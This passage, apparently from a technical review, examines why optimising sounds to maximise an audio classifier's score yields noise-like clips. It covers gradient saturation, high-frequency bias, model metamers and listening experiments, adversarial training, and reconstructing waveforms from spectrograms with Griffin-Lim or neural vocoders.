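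Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, had this problem with a detector of singing in music. The predicted probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps, and the search stopped. They switched to the score before the sigmoid, which has no upper limit. This lets the search continue, but it can go too far. With one of their worst settings, the score reached 78 and the spectrograms contained peaks about ten times larger than those of real music. Bhattacharya and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a classifier with many classes by adding a term that widens the gap between the target's score and the runner-up's until it reaches a fixed margin.

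Saturation is the easiest cause to confirm, since anyone running a search can watch the gradient shrink, and the easiest to fix. However, fixing it does not make the results sound natural. Bisig and Wegner maximised filter activations rather than an output probability and still got noisy sounds from the deeper layers.

### Energy and loudness

The gradient is the direction that raises the score most for a given amount of squared change in the samples. Squared change counts a change at 100 Hz the same as an equally large one at 4,000 Hz, and a change in a pause the same as one in the middle of a loud vowel. But hearing is most sensitive at a few thousand hertz, and loud sounds hide quieter ones close to them in time and frequency, an effect called masking.

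The mismatch affects what the search finds as well as how it sounds. Suppose two frequency bands distinguish "yes" from "no" equally well. In the low band, "yes" averages +1 and "no" averages −1, and recordings of the same word typically vary by 1. In the high band, these numbers are 100 times smaller. The best linear classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives the low band a weight of 1 and the high band a weight of 0.01/0.01² = 100. A change of 0.01 in the high band therefore moves the score as far as a change of 1 in the low band, with a ten-thousandth of the energy. Because of these weights, gradient steps put almost all of their change into the high band.

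Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for two classes whose data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The classifier is vulnerable because the data vary more in some directions than others, while squared distance treats all directions equally. For a fixed total variance, it is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. Speech is far from this case because most of its energy is at low frequencies, so the theory predicts results with too much high-frequency hiss.

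There is little direct evidence from audio, and it comes from studies that hide a small perturbation in real speech. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes perturbations with about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, spread evenly over time like a steady background hiss, which may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), perturbations that avoided the highest and lowest frequencies reduced automatic quality scores less than random noise of the same energy. *MUTE* (2026), a method for protecting voices from misuse, concentrates its perturbation where the speech is loud so that it stands out less as separate noise. These conclusions rest on automatic measures or design reasoning, not listening tests. They fit what is known about masking, and suggest that inversions sound so much worse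 than attacks on existing recordings because a search that starts from noise has no speech to hide the hiss.

### Real information or an artefact?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial structure contains real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

Ilyas and colleagues hold that the information is real. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. For a label y that is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful if, on average over the data,

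E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A classifier learns non-robust features when they help it classify real data. Small changes to the input can reverse these features, and people may be unable to perceive them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new network trained only on this dataset nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, they altered all the pictures in each class towards one fixed other class and labelled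 them with it, so the visible content consistently suggested the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. The alterations must have contained something that helps to classify real pictures.

Others see adversarial structure mainly as an artefact. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to near-linear networks with many inputs, and *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) attributes it to strides and pooling. Gorton and Lewis point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Suppose the direction for "six" overlaps by 0.05 with those of 200 other features. Activating each of the others by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to "six", although nothing in the input resembles the word. Real recordings rarely activate so many features in the right combination,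 but an optimiser can search for inputs that do. Such an input would resemble noise because it mixes many unrelated things.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made these networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly.

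The two views lead to different expectations about an inverted "yes" that sounds like static. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the static contains patterns that real recordings of "yes" also contain, too faint or fine for people to notice. Other networks trained on similar recordings should then tend to label it "yes", and a network trained on many such clips should do better than chance on real speech. Adding a prior to make the clip sound natural would hide part of what the classifier uses, an objection Ilyas and colleagues raise against priors in general. If the static is an artefact, mainly the network that produced it, or networks with a similar design, should label it "yes". Changing the network's strides should change the static, and a prior would remove little of interest.

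The two accounts lead to some of the same expectations. Goodfellow and colleagues also expect perturbations to transfer, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment too, since the interfering features are also useful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. In small artificial networks, adversarial training discarded the non-robust features, which left the networks with fewer features to represent.

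Most of the audio evidence concerns transfer between models, and much of it favours the artefact view. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, reports that attempts to transfer optimised perturbations had largely failed, unlike similar attempts with images. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) also reports poor transfer, though perturbations tied to low-level acoustic properties transferred better. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations transferred between two speech recognisers of the same family but had no effect on one with a different architecture. Feather and colleagues found that metamers generated from one network's late layers were mostly unrecognisable to other networks.

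Other results suggest that the structure isn't arbitrary. Hwang and colleagues' waveforms transferred best to a recogniser whose training data overlapped with that of the original recogniser. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) links perturbations to systematic changes in speech sounds, such as vowels shifting towards a neutral "uh". Neither result is strong, but both are easier to explain if the perturbations exploit something in speech itself.

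Adversarial perturbations probably exploit both features of the data and quirks of the individual network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested perturbed images on four copies of a network, trained the same way but from different random starting weights. Some perturbations also fooled the copies, so they apparently used features of the data. Others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, worked only on the original network. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the very small perturbations, while larger perturbations mostly used features of the data.

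An inversion usually has no limit on how far the clip can change, so this result suggests it should mostly use features of the data. That is a guess from images, but it is easy to check by training a few copies of the audio classifier and running them on the clip. A test that needs no extra training may also work. Crawford and colleagues applied the small shifts, rotations and colour changes from training to their adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time, but 86% of the images deliberately built not to fool the copies went back to the correct label. The audio version would be to shift the clip slightly in time, or add whatever background noise was used in training, and see whether the score stays high.

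Adversarial structure doesn't have to sound like noise, either. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attack changes a set of speech features and a vocoder turns them back into sound. In one example, the mel spectrograms of the altered and original clips had a correlation of 0.97. When such clips were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones, the target recogniser's word error rate was still 78%. Bhattacharya and colleagues altered the compressed representation inside an audio codec, and a classifier of city sounds assigned 97% of the resulting clips to the class they had chosen, but they did not measure how the clips sound. Removing the hiss from an inverted clip therefore doesn't guarantee that the adversarial structure has gone.

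## Can people recognise sounds that a network treats as the same?

A good word recogniser gives the same label to recordings of a hundred people saying "yes" in a hundred rooms, so its late layers must discard most of what differs between them. Human listeners also hear the same word in all of those recordings. Feather and colleagues used model metamers to test whether networks and people ignore the same differences.

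The term "metamer" comes from research on human senses. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are physically different, but each of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor responds equally to both, so people can't tell them apart. These lights are metamers for a person. Similarly, a recording and its model metamer are physically different sounds that a network treats as the same.

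If a network discards only details that people also ignore when they identify a word, any sound that gives the same activations as a real "yes" should sound like "yes" to people. If they hear only static, the network is discarding something that people need to recognise the word.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A network that copied its input would explain nothing about hearing, but it would pass perfectly because the only sound that matched a recording would be the recording itself.

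### From white noise to a match

Feather and colleagues made their metamers by representation inversion, starting from very quiet white noise and running 24,000 steps for each metamer. They capped the size of each step and halved the cap every 3,000 steps, so the cap for the last 3,000 steps was 1/128 of the initial cap.

Feather and colleagues also had to alter the gradient slightly. A unit that turns a negative input into zero normally passes no gradient back, and white noise left many units stuck at zero, which made some layers hard to match. They therefore let the gradient through these units at the layer they were matching.

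The match is never exact, so each metamer had to pass two checks. One compared the activations of the metamer with those of the recording, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

Here x stands for the recording's activations and y for the metamer's. If the difference between them is a tenth of the size of x, the ratio is 20 dB. To set a standard, Feather and colleagues calculated the same three measures for a million random pairs of training recordings. A metamer counted only if it matched its recording better than chance on all three. The network also had to give the metamer and the recording the same word label.

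These checks are much stricter than the test used in the attack on SincNet, which counted a clip as a success if the right speaker scored higher than everyone else. A metamer has to reproduce the whole pattern of activations at a stage, so if people can't recognise it, a poor search is less likely to be the reason.

The classic test of a metamer is whether people can distinguish it from the original. Feather and colleagues instead asked people only which word they heard. Someone comparing two clips can use differences in the voice, the room or the background hum. A network trained only to identify words is likely to discard this information, and its metamers would then fail the classic test even if the network identified words exactly as people do. Recognition is a more lenient test. A metamer that fails it would also fail the classic test, because people can easily tell an unrecognisable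 sound from clear speech.

### Listening to two word recognisers

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, first ran the test on image and speech networks. People recognised the metamers from early layers but not those from deep ones. This was partly due to aliasing. Changing the pooling in the audio networks to reduce aliasing made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from the deepest layers stayed unrecognisable.

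The 2023 study by Feather and colleagues tested two new audio networks in more detail. Both begin with a cochleagram, a spectrogram-like picture of the sound computed with filters modelled on the inner ear. Training changes only the layers after this stage. In one network, those layers follow ResNet50, a 50-layer design widely used for images. The other has a simpler design with nine stages. Both learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip.

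For the listening experiments, Feather and colleagues took 400 clips of clean speech, each with a different word at its centre, and made metamers of every clip from several stages of each network. Listeners typed the word they heard, choosing from a list of 793, so a random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. Each listener heard only one version of each clip, either the original or a metamer, so they could not identify a metamer by remembering the original.

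The listeners took part online, which could have added errors unrelated to the metamers. To limit this, Feather and colleagues required a headphone test and a short trial run, and mixed 16 clearly spoken single words into the main experiment. They excluded anyone who got more than one of those words wrong. Of the 377 people who started, the analysis included 120, with 20 in each of six experiments. Their accuracy on the real recordings was comparable to that of laboratory participants, who got about 86% right.

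For both networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell sharply at the late stages, although the networks still labelled them correctly. The late-stage metamers sounded like noise and also looked like noise in cochleagrams. Yet each one produces almost the same activations at the matched stage as the spoken word does.

Feather and colleagues found the same decline in ten image networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than the rest. Training with labels does not seem to be the cause. Four more image networks learned without labels, mostly by giving similar activations to altered versions of the same picture, and people were little better at recognising their late-stage metamers. These networks were trained to ignore certain changes, but they evidently learned to ignore many others too.

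The audio evidence is narrower because it comes from networks of one general type, all trained on labelled speech. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since applied the method to networks that process items and the links between them. Nobody appears to have published a metamer study of newer speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, which learn from far more audio. The image results suggest that more data and training without labels would not be enough to make these models' metamers recognisable, but that is a guess until somebody tests them on listeners.

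### Training on altered sounds

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the search. At each training step, the software finds a small change to the input that pushes the network away from the correct word, then trains the network on the altered input with the correct label. Over many steps, the network becomes less sensitive to such changes.

It was not obvious that adversarial training would make metamers more recognisable. It makes a network less sensitive to changes that people barely notice, whereas metamers are unrecognisable because the network is insensitive to changes that people notice easily. Reducing a network's sensitivity to the first kind of change need not increase its sensitivity to the second.

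Feather and colleagues trained five audio networks on altered waveforms, using two network designs and several limits on the size of the change. Listeners recognised metamers from four of these networks significantly better than those from the matching standard network. The exception was a ResNet50 version trained with relatively large changes, although listeners did recognise metamers from the same design better when the limit was half as large.

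Every network trained on altered cochleagrams had more recognisable metamers than both the standard network and the same design trained on altered waveforms. This may be because the cochleagram's filters resemble the ear's, so a limit on changes to the cochleagram corresponds more closely to what people can hear than a limit on changes to the waveform does.

As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks on random changes of the same size. These did not bring the same benefit as changes that misled the network, so exposure to slightly noisy sounds can't explain the improvement. Even with the best training, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

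People who visualise image networks usually take the simpler approach of penalising rough-looking results during the search. Feather and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early deep image network, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, and they were still much harder to recognise than real photographs.

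The penalty also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first stage passed the checks. Feather and colleagues had to choose a different strength for each group of stages. The metamers that passed still tended to match less well than those made without a penalty, so some of the gain in plausibility came with a loss of faithfulness.

Adversarial training avoids this trade-off because the search has no prior. A recognisable metamer from an adversarially trained network reflects what that network computes. But we may learn little about the original network from it, because retraining changes which patterns a network relies on. An engineer who wants to know why an existing speech recogniser makes mistakes can't find out by studying a retrained replacement. The method is more useful to someone still designing a classifier who wants one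 whose reconstructions people can understand.

### Robustness and brain responses

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but a robust network's metamers are not necessarily recognisable. For example, a classifier that output "yes" for every sound would be perfectly robust, because no change to a clip could alter its answer. But every possible sound, including static, would be a metamer at its output.

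Across 17 audio networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated at 0.63. Nearly all of this correlation came from the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relationship. They then tested 25 adversarially trained image networks and found a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, a moderate relationship is still possible.

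A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing. One version filtered out high frequencies before shrinking the image, to reduce aliasing. The other used fixed first-stage filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain, with noise added to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the original, but people recognised the metamers of the version with less aliasing much more often. Most of this advantage was at the intermediate stages, with little at the final ones, much as in the 2019 audio experiment.

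How well people recognised a network's metamers was also only weakly related to how well the network predicted brain activity. The brain data came from eight people who had listened to 165 short natural sounds in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. For each voxel, a small block of the brain in the scan, Feather and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the activations at one stage of a network to the responses to about half of the sounds, then predicted the responses to the rest. They compared the accuracy of these predictions with how well people recognised metamers from the same stage.

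Across all auditory cortex voxels, the correlation between a network's brain-prediction score and the recognisability of its metamers was −0.06. In the voxels that respond most to speech it was 0.58, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 17 networks, all variants of two designs. The margin of error around −0.06 is roughly 0.5 in either direction. The result doesn't rule out a connection, but it means a good brain-prediction score doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers.

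Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) give one reason why a model's ability to predict brain responses can be misleading. Many features of natural sounds tend to occur together, so a model can predict the brain's response from one feature when the brain is actually responding to another. To separate such features, the researchers made synthetic sounds that produced the same responses as natural ones in a standard model of the auditory cortex, and played both kinds to people in a scanner. The brain responses were similar in the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, but differed in the areas beyond it. The model was therefore missing something that those areas respond to. The experiment showed this without requiring anyone to identify a word.

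### Playing one network's metamers to another

Feather and colleagues also tested other networks in place of the listeners. A second network would recognise the first one's metamers if it ignored everything the first one ignores. Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network, so they concluded that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network rather than required by the task.

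Metamers from the standard audio network based on ResNet50 transferred better than those from the equivalent image network. Feather and colleagues suggest that this is because all of the audio networks use the same cochleagram stage, and so lose the same information there.

Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise, particularly when the adversarial changes were made to the cochleagram. This suggests that the training removes some of the network's peculiar invariances rather than replacing them with new ones, which would probably have left the metamers just as hard for other networks to recognise. Some of those other networks had also gone through adversarial training, so the improvement might reflect side effects they shared. But shared side effects can't explain why people also recognised these metamers better.

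The 2023 study also reports that, across 144 stages of the audio networks, how well people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. This is partly unsurprising because early-stage metamers closely resemble the original recordings, so almost any listener or network should recognise them. The correlation would be more informative within a single late stage. Engineers may still find it useful, since they could test metamers on a few other networks before paying people to listen.

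Each person might also have peculiar invariances, as the networks do. A sound that is a perfect metamer of "yes" for one person might be static to everyone else. Feather and colleagues can't test this directly, because making such a sound would require access to a person's neural responses and a way to calculate gradients through them. For vision, *MAME* describes a partial substitute that uses people's judgements to guide the search for metamers. The main argument against people having such peculiar invariances is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing each removed some of the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't need so many.

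### The search and the task

A late stage has a huge number of metamers for each recording, and the search returns only one of them. Another search method might find one that sounds like speech, and at least one always exists because the original recording matches itself. However, a network with human invariances should have no unrecognisable metamers, so a single well-matched metamer that people cannot recognise is enough to show a difference, even if others sound like speech.

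The search could still affect comparisons between networks. Adversarial training might change the gradients so that the search tends to reach speech-like metamers, even though just as many unrecognisable ones exist. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this, but they can't exclude it. Researchers could test it by searching each network for metamers that other networks fail to recognise, and checking whether these are harder to find after adversarial training.

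Small errors in the matching are a less likely explanation. In the image experiments, metamers with better matches were no easier to recognise. Changing the optimisation method altered how the metamers looked, but people still recognised few of them.

The choice of task matters more. Naming one word out of 793 requires a lot of detail, and a sound can keep the rhythm of speech or the character of a voice even when the word is unrecognisable. Such a sound would get the same recognition score as plain static. In the image task, people chose from only 16 categories and could do better than chance even with badly distorted pictures. This difference makes it hard to compare the sizes of the audio and image effects.

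The networks also had only one task, while people hear the word, the voice and the room at the same time. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent the word and the voice separately, so that either can be read without interference from the other, rather than discarding the voice to identify the word. If so, a network trained on words alone would be the wrong comparison, and training on several tasks at once might make its metamers more recognisable to people. They also expect generative models, which estimate how probable a sound is given its cause, to have fewer unrecognisable metamers. As of 2023, they knew of no such model that recognised speech as well as people do.

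### Unnatural sounds that people still categorise

A study of brain activity shows how much the task can matter. In *Deep Sound Synthesis Matched to Brain Activity Recapitulates Preferential Responses* (2026), Xing, Formisano and Riecke recorded activity from regions of the auditory cortex that respond most to speech or to music, and used a deep network to turn the activity patterns into sounds. The sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, but they produced similar category responses in people's cortex and behaviour.

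Xing and colleagues conclude that the auditory cortex uses abstract representations of speech and music that can't be reduced to the natural acoustic features of either. An earlier version of the work, *Deep Sound Synthesis Reveals Novel Category-Defining Sound Features*, focused more on the synthesised sounds and described them as revealing fundamental features behind the two categories. On either interpretation, a reconstruction can be acoustically strange and still contain something that people use to categorise sounds, so a wrong-looking spectrogram isn't enough reason to dismiss an inverted clip.

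This is consistent with the metamer experiments. Speech and music are broad categories, and a sound with no recognisable words might seem speech-like because of its rhythm alone. Xing and colleagues also matched their sounds to human brain activity, whereas Feather and colleagues matched theirs only to a network, so it is less surprising that the sounds from Xing and colleagues affected human brains. Asking listeners whether late-stage metamers sound more like speech or music would make the two studies easier to compare.

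The brain result is hard to interpret because some of the unnatural character of the sounds could have come from the network used to synthesise them, not from the cortex. Park, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Natural sounds can be reconstructed from human neuroimaging data*, also translated activity in the auditory cortex into network features, but then used a generative model to turn the features into audio. Their reconstructions were perceptually plausible across many kinds of sound. How natural the reconstructions sound therefore seems to depend partly on the method of synthesis.

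### Do metamers matter for real recordings?

Networks often judge natural sounds much as people do, including in experiments on speech, pitch and sound location. Feather and colleagues see no conflict between this and the metamer results. Training does little to determine how a network behaves on unnatural sounds such as metamers, which don't occur in ordinary use, so networks that agree on speech can still disagree about metamers.

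Researchers therefore continue to use such networks as models of hearing. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* describes networks that learned to recognise words or locate sounds from simulated auditory nerve signals, with normal hearing or with an implant. It acknowledges that such networks differ from people in significant ways. For each task, it averages the results of at least three network designs, which is a sensible precaution if the unrecognisable metamers mostly come from the peculiarities of individual networks. In practice, the designs gave similar results.

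The image experiments also suggest that the recognisability of a network's metamers is a poor guide to its ordinary performance. Feather and colleagues compared the recognisability of 26 networks' metamers with the networks' accuracy on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17 on two common benchmarks, and neither was significant. For someone who only wants to know how often a speech recogniser will fail on noisy phone calls, testing it on such calls is more useful than examining its metamers.

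The metamers matter much more when software uses a network to create or modify sound. Suppose an engineer trains a program to clean up noisy speech by making the word recogniser's activations match those for clean speech. Static can produce nearly the same activations as a spoken word, so a program that matches them perfectly could still return something that nobody understands. Feather and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch between networks and listeners to hinder speech enhancement.

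## Does it help to optimise a spectrogram instead?

Many classifiers take a spectrogram as input, so the search can adjust the spectrogram's values instead of the waveform's. A separate program can then turn the finished spectrogram into sound. The gradient steps work as before, but the search no longer has to deal with phase.

Optimising a spectrogram also changes which sounds a search can reach with small changes to its input. Classifiers usually take the logarithm of the energy, and adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the energy by the same factor in quiet and loud bands. Quiet and loud bands vary by similar amounts on a logarithmic scale, which should remove most of a waveform search's bias towards quiet high frequencies.

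### More spectrograms than sounds

The singing detector that Mishra and colleagues studied, for example, takes clips of about 1.6 seconds at 22,050 samples a second, cut into 115 overlapping frames that start 315 samples apart. Each clip therefore has 115 × 315 = 36,225 samples. Each frame is 1,024 samples long and its Fourier transform gives magnitudes at 513 frequencies, so the full magnitude spectrogram has 115 × 513 = 58,995 values.

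A clip with about 36,200 adjustable numbers can't produce every combination of 58,995 values, so most tables of that size aren't the spectrogram of any real sound. For example, no recording has a spectrogram with a loud click in frame 50 and silence in frames 49 and 51. Neighbouring frames share 709 samples, and frames 49 and 51 together contain every sample of frame 50, so if both are silent, frame 50 must be silent too.

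A spectrogram is consistent if some waveform produces it. *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction* (Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama, 2008) derives the conditions that a table of magnitudes and phases must meet to be consistent. A classifier computes a score for any table, consistent or not, so optimising a spectrogram can end with a score that no recording could get.

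The detector's actual input is a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, which has only 9,200 values, about a quarter of the number of samples in the clip. The clip can therefore change slightly in at least 27,000 independent directions without changing its mel spectrogram. Near the top of the range, for example, neighbouring bands are about 260 Hz apart, so the spectrogram doesn't separate the two harmonics that a deep voice has in that space. It also leaves out everything above 8,000 Hz. A mel spectrogram can still be inconsistent, since its frames overlap too, but each consistent one fits a huge number of sounds.

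### From magnitudes back to a waveform

The standard way to recover a waveform from magnitudes alone is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which dates from the 1980s. Gerkmann, Krawczyk-Becker and Le Roux (2015) describe it as a search for the waveform x whose magnitudes |X| come closest to a target table A. It reduces the distance

d(x, A) = Σ (|X| − A)²

summed over all frequencies and frames. The steps are simple:

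1. Give every value in the target table a random phase.
2. Turn each frame back into samples and add the overlapping frames together to make a waveform.
3. Compute the spectrogram of that waveform. Its magnitudes will differ from the target wherever overlapping frames disagreed.
4. Keep the new phases, put the target magnitudes back and return to step 2.

No round increases the distance, though the algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum.

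The phases of neighbouring frames have to fit together. A steady 440 Hz tone, for example, completes 440 × 315 / 22,050 = 6.29 cycles in the 315 samples between one frame and the next, so its phase must advance by 0.29 of a cycle each time. With random phases, some neighbouring frames reinforce each other and others partly cancel, which makes the tone waver. Repeating the steps gradually brings the frames into agreement.

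When the table comes from a real recording, some set of phases makes all the frames agree. No such phases exist for an inconsistent table, so the algorithm can only find a compromise, and the finished sound has a different spectrogram from the one the classifier scored. Gerkmann and colleagues list echo, smearing and modulations among the artefacts that can occur when the magnitudes are estimates rather than measurements. Oyamada, Kameoka and colleagues (2018), in *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms*, note that the algorithm may never produce good audio from an artificially created spectrogram, however long it runs.

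An inconsistent magnitude spectrogram can produce two unrelated sounds, so one that looks like speech may not sound like it. Gerkmann and colleagues describe such a spectrogram, derived from that of a speech recording, that yields either similar speech or a piece of rock music, depending on the phases. This works by choosing phases that make neighbouring frames cancel by the right amount.

The conversion also blurs fine detail. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* compares inconsistent spectrograms with their consistent versions and describes the effect as smoothing along both time and frequency. In *Sparse Pursuit and Dictionary Learning for Blind Source Separation* (2018), which separates instruments in a recording, this helped because Griffin-Lim smoothed away some artefacts of the separation. In an inversion, however, the blurred detail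 may have produced the classifier's high score.

A mel spectrogram adds a step, because the software must first estimate 513 magnitudes per frame from 80 band energies. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) avoids the problem by masking parts of a real recording's full spectrogram and reusing the recording's phases, but a search that starts from noise has no recording whose phases it can reuse.

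### What a vocoder adds

Griffin-Lim looks only for phases that fit together and, as *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) points out, does not use any knowledge of what kind of sound it is reconstructing. Learned methods do use such knowledge, and they usually sound better. Oyamada and colleagues trained a network on speech to improve the output of five Griffin-Lim rounds. Five listeners preferred its results to those of 400 rounds of Griffin-Lim alone in 76% of 50 pairs. Even so, *SoundPlot* (2026), which describes a birdsong analysis tool, notes that Griffin-Lim remains common in analysis because it is fast and needs no training data.

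A neural vocoder trained on speech can make almost any mel spectrogram sound like speech, including one that no recording could have. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) expect that, because of its training, a vocoder will tend to turn distorted features back into the real speech they came from. This is useful in a telephone, but in an inversion the vocoder may replace the strange patterns that the classifier responded to with ordinary speech sounds, without a listener being able to tell.

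Wu and colleagues studied a related effect in a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They altered recordings slightly to mislead the system, then converted them to mel spectrograms and back to audio. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

| Conversion | Unaltered recordings | Altered recordings |
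|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 90.6% |
| Neural vocoder | 3.4% | 52.2% |
| Griffin-Lim from the mel spectrogram | 3.8% | 49.8% |

These figures are for the second-weakest of four attack strengths. Both conversions removed part of the adversarial structure and left the evidence in real speech almost intact. Wu and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that flags a recording if its score changes too much after conversion. With the vocoder, it detected 97% of the altered recordings and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. With Griffin-Lim, which distorts genuine speech more, it detected about 85%.

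The same check works for an inversion. The researcher converts the optimised spectrogram to sound, passes the sound through the classifier and compares the new score with the old one. A large drop means the sound has lost much of what the classifier responded to. A steady score is harder to interpret, because the vocoder may have added evidence, such as a vowel between the two hisses of "six". Trying a second vocoder would help, since Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* that different reconstruction models keep, reshape or suppress the same fine pattern in a spectrogram.

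### Searching through the spectrogram

Researchers can avoid the conversion by making the spectrogram calculation the first layer of the network, as Herrmann did in *Immersions* and Feather and colleagues did for their metamers. This works because the Fourier transform, the magnitudes, the sums over bands and the logarithm all have usable derivatives. Every step of the search then produces a waveform, and the network scores the sound that people will hear.

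The disadvantage is that phase becomes a problem again. Gradient steps do little to remove the starting noise from the 27,000 directions that don't affect the mel spectrogram, so the result can still sound rough, like noise, even when the energy in each band looks orderly. The closely related Griffin-Lim algorithm also searches for a waveform with a suitable spectrogram, but its target is a fixed spectrogram instead of a class score.

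*Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) optimises sounds of 729 samples for the filters of a network that takes raw waveforms, and discards the phase only afterwards, when it plots their spectra. The frequencies the filters responded to most strongly were spaced roughly as on the mel scale. Filters trained on everyday acoustic scenes concentrated more on low frequencies than those trained on other kinds of audio. The plots show which frequencies a filter responds to most strongly, but not whether the optimised sounds resemble anything.

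### Constraints written by hand

Whether the search adjusts samples or spectrogram values, it usually needs a penalty or some other rule that favours likely sounds. The simplest penalties limit the size of the values. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and tends to push the unimportant ones to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds up their squares and mainly discourages large peaks. Some speech recognisers rescale their spectrograms so that zero is the average level rather than silence, and a size penalty then pulls the result towards average energy.

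A smoothness penalty compares neighbouring values across time t and frequency f:

R(x) = Σ (x_{f,t+1} − x_{f,t})² + Σ (x_{f+1,t} − x_{f,t})²

This removes speckle, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it also discourages real edges in images. This may be a bigger problem in a spectrogram, where a held note is a thin horizontal line and a drum hit is a thin vertical one. Penalising only the differences across time would preserve the note but still blur the drum hit. When Feather and colleagues tried a smoothness penalty on images, people recognised more of the metamers, but the activations matched less well.

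Another method shifts the input by a small random amount before each step, which discourages patterns that work in only one exact position. This should reduce patterns caused by pooling. The singing detector pools three frames into one at two stages, so its alignment with the input repeats every nine frames, or 129 milliseconds. Random shifts over that range would cover every alignment. *Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations* (2024) uses random transformations to reduce noise in optimised spectrograms of mouse pups' calls.

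Some transformations that work for photographs make little sense for sound. Olah and colleagues rotated their images by up to five degrees, and a dog rotated that far is still recognisable. Rotating a spectrogram, however, turns a steady note into a glide. Shifting it in time is harmless, but shifting it in frequency changes the pitch and can turn one vowel into another.

A search can also adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the input, as in the wav2vec 2.0 experiments, with each wave scaled by a factor s(f) that is smaller at high frequencies. A gradient step then changes the component at frequency f by s(f)² times the ordinary amount. For a waveform with s(f) = 1/f, a component at 4,000 Hz changes 1,600 times more slowly than one at 100 Hz with the same gradient. For a spectrogram, f is how quickly the values vary across the table, so the method slows the growth of fine speckle,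 not of high-pitched sound.

The scaling damps fine-grained artefacts, as does an optimiser that chooses a separate step size for each wave. With plain gradient steps, rewriting the input as a sum of waves changes nothing by itself. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which applies this kind of search to images, instead describes the frequency representation as inherently suppressing these artefacts. Olah and colleagues note that fine patterns can still form under scaling if the gradient consistently favours them, although in practice the method seems to reduce them.

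Masking penalties try to match the limits of hearing more closely. A tone of 70 decibels at 1,000 Hz usually hides one of 40 decibels at 1,100 Hz, for example. Given a recording, software can estimate a threshold θ for each cell of the spectrogram, below which an added sound is inaudible, and penalise only what exceeds it:

R = Σ max(0, D − θ)

where D is the level of the sound that the search has added. Designers of attacks on speech recognisers use such penalties to hide a perturbation under real speech.

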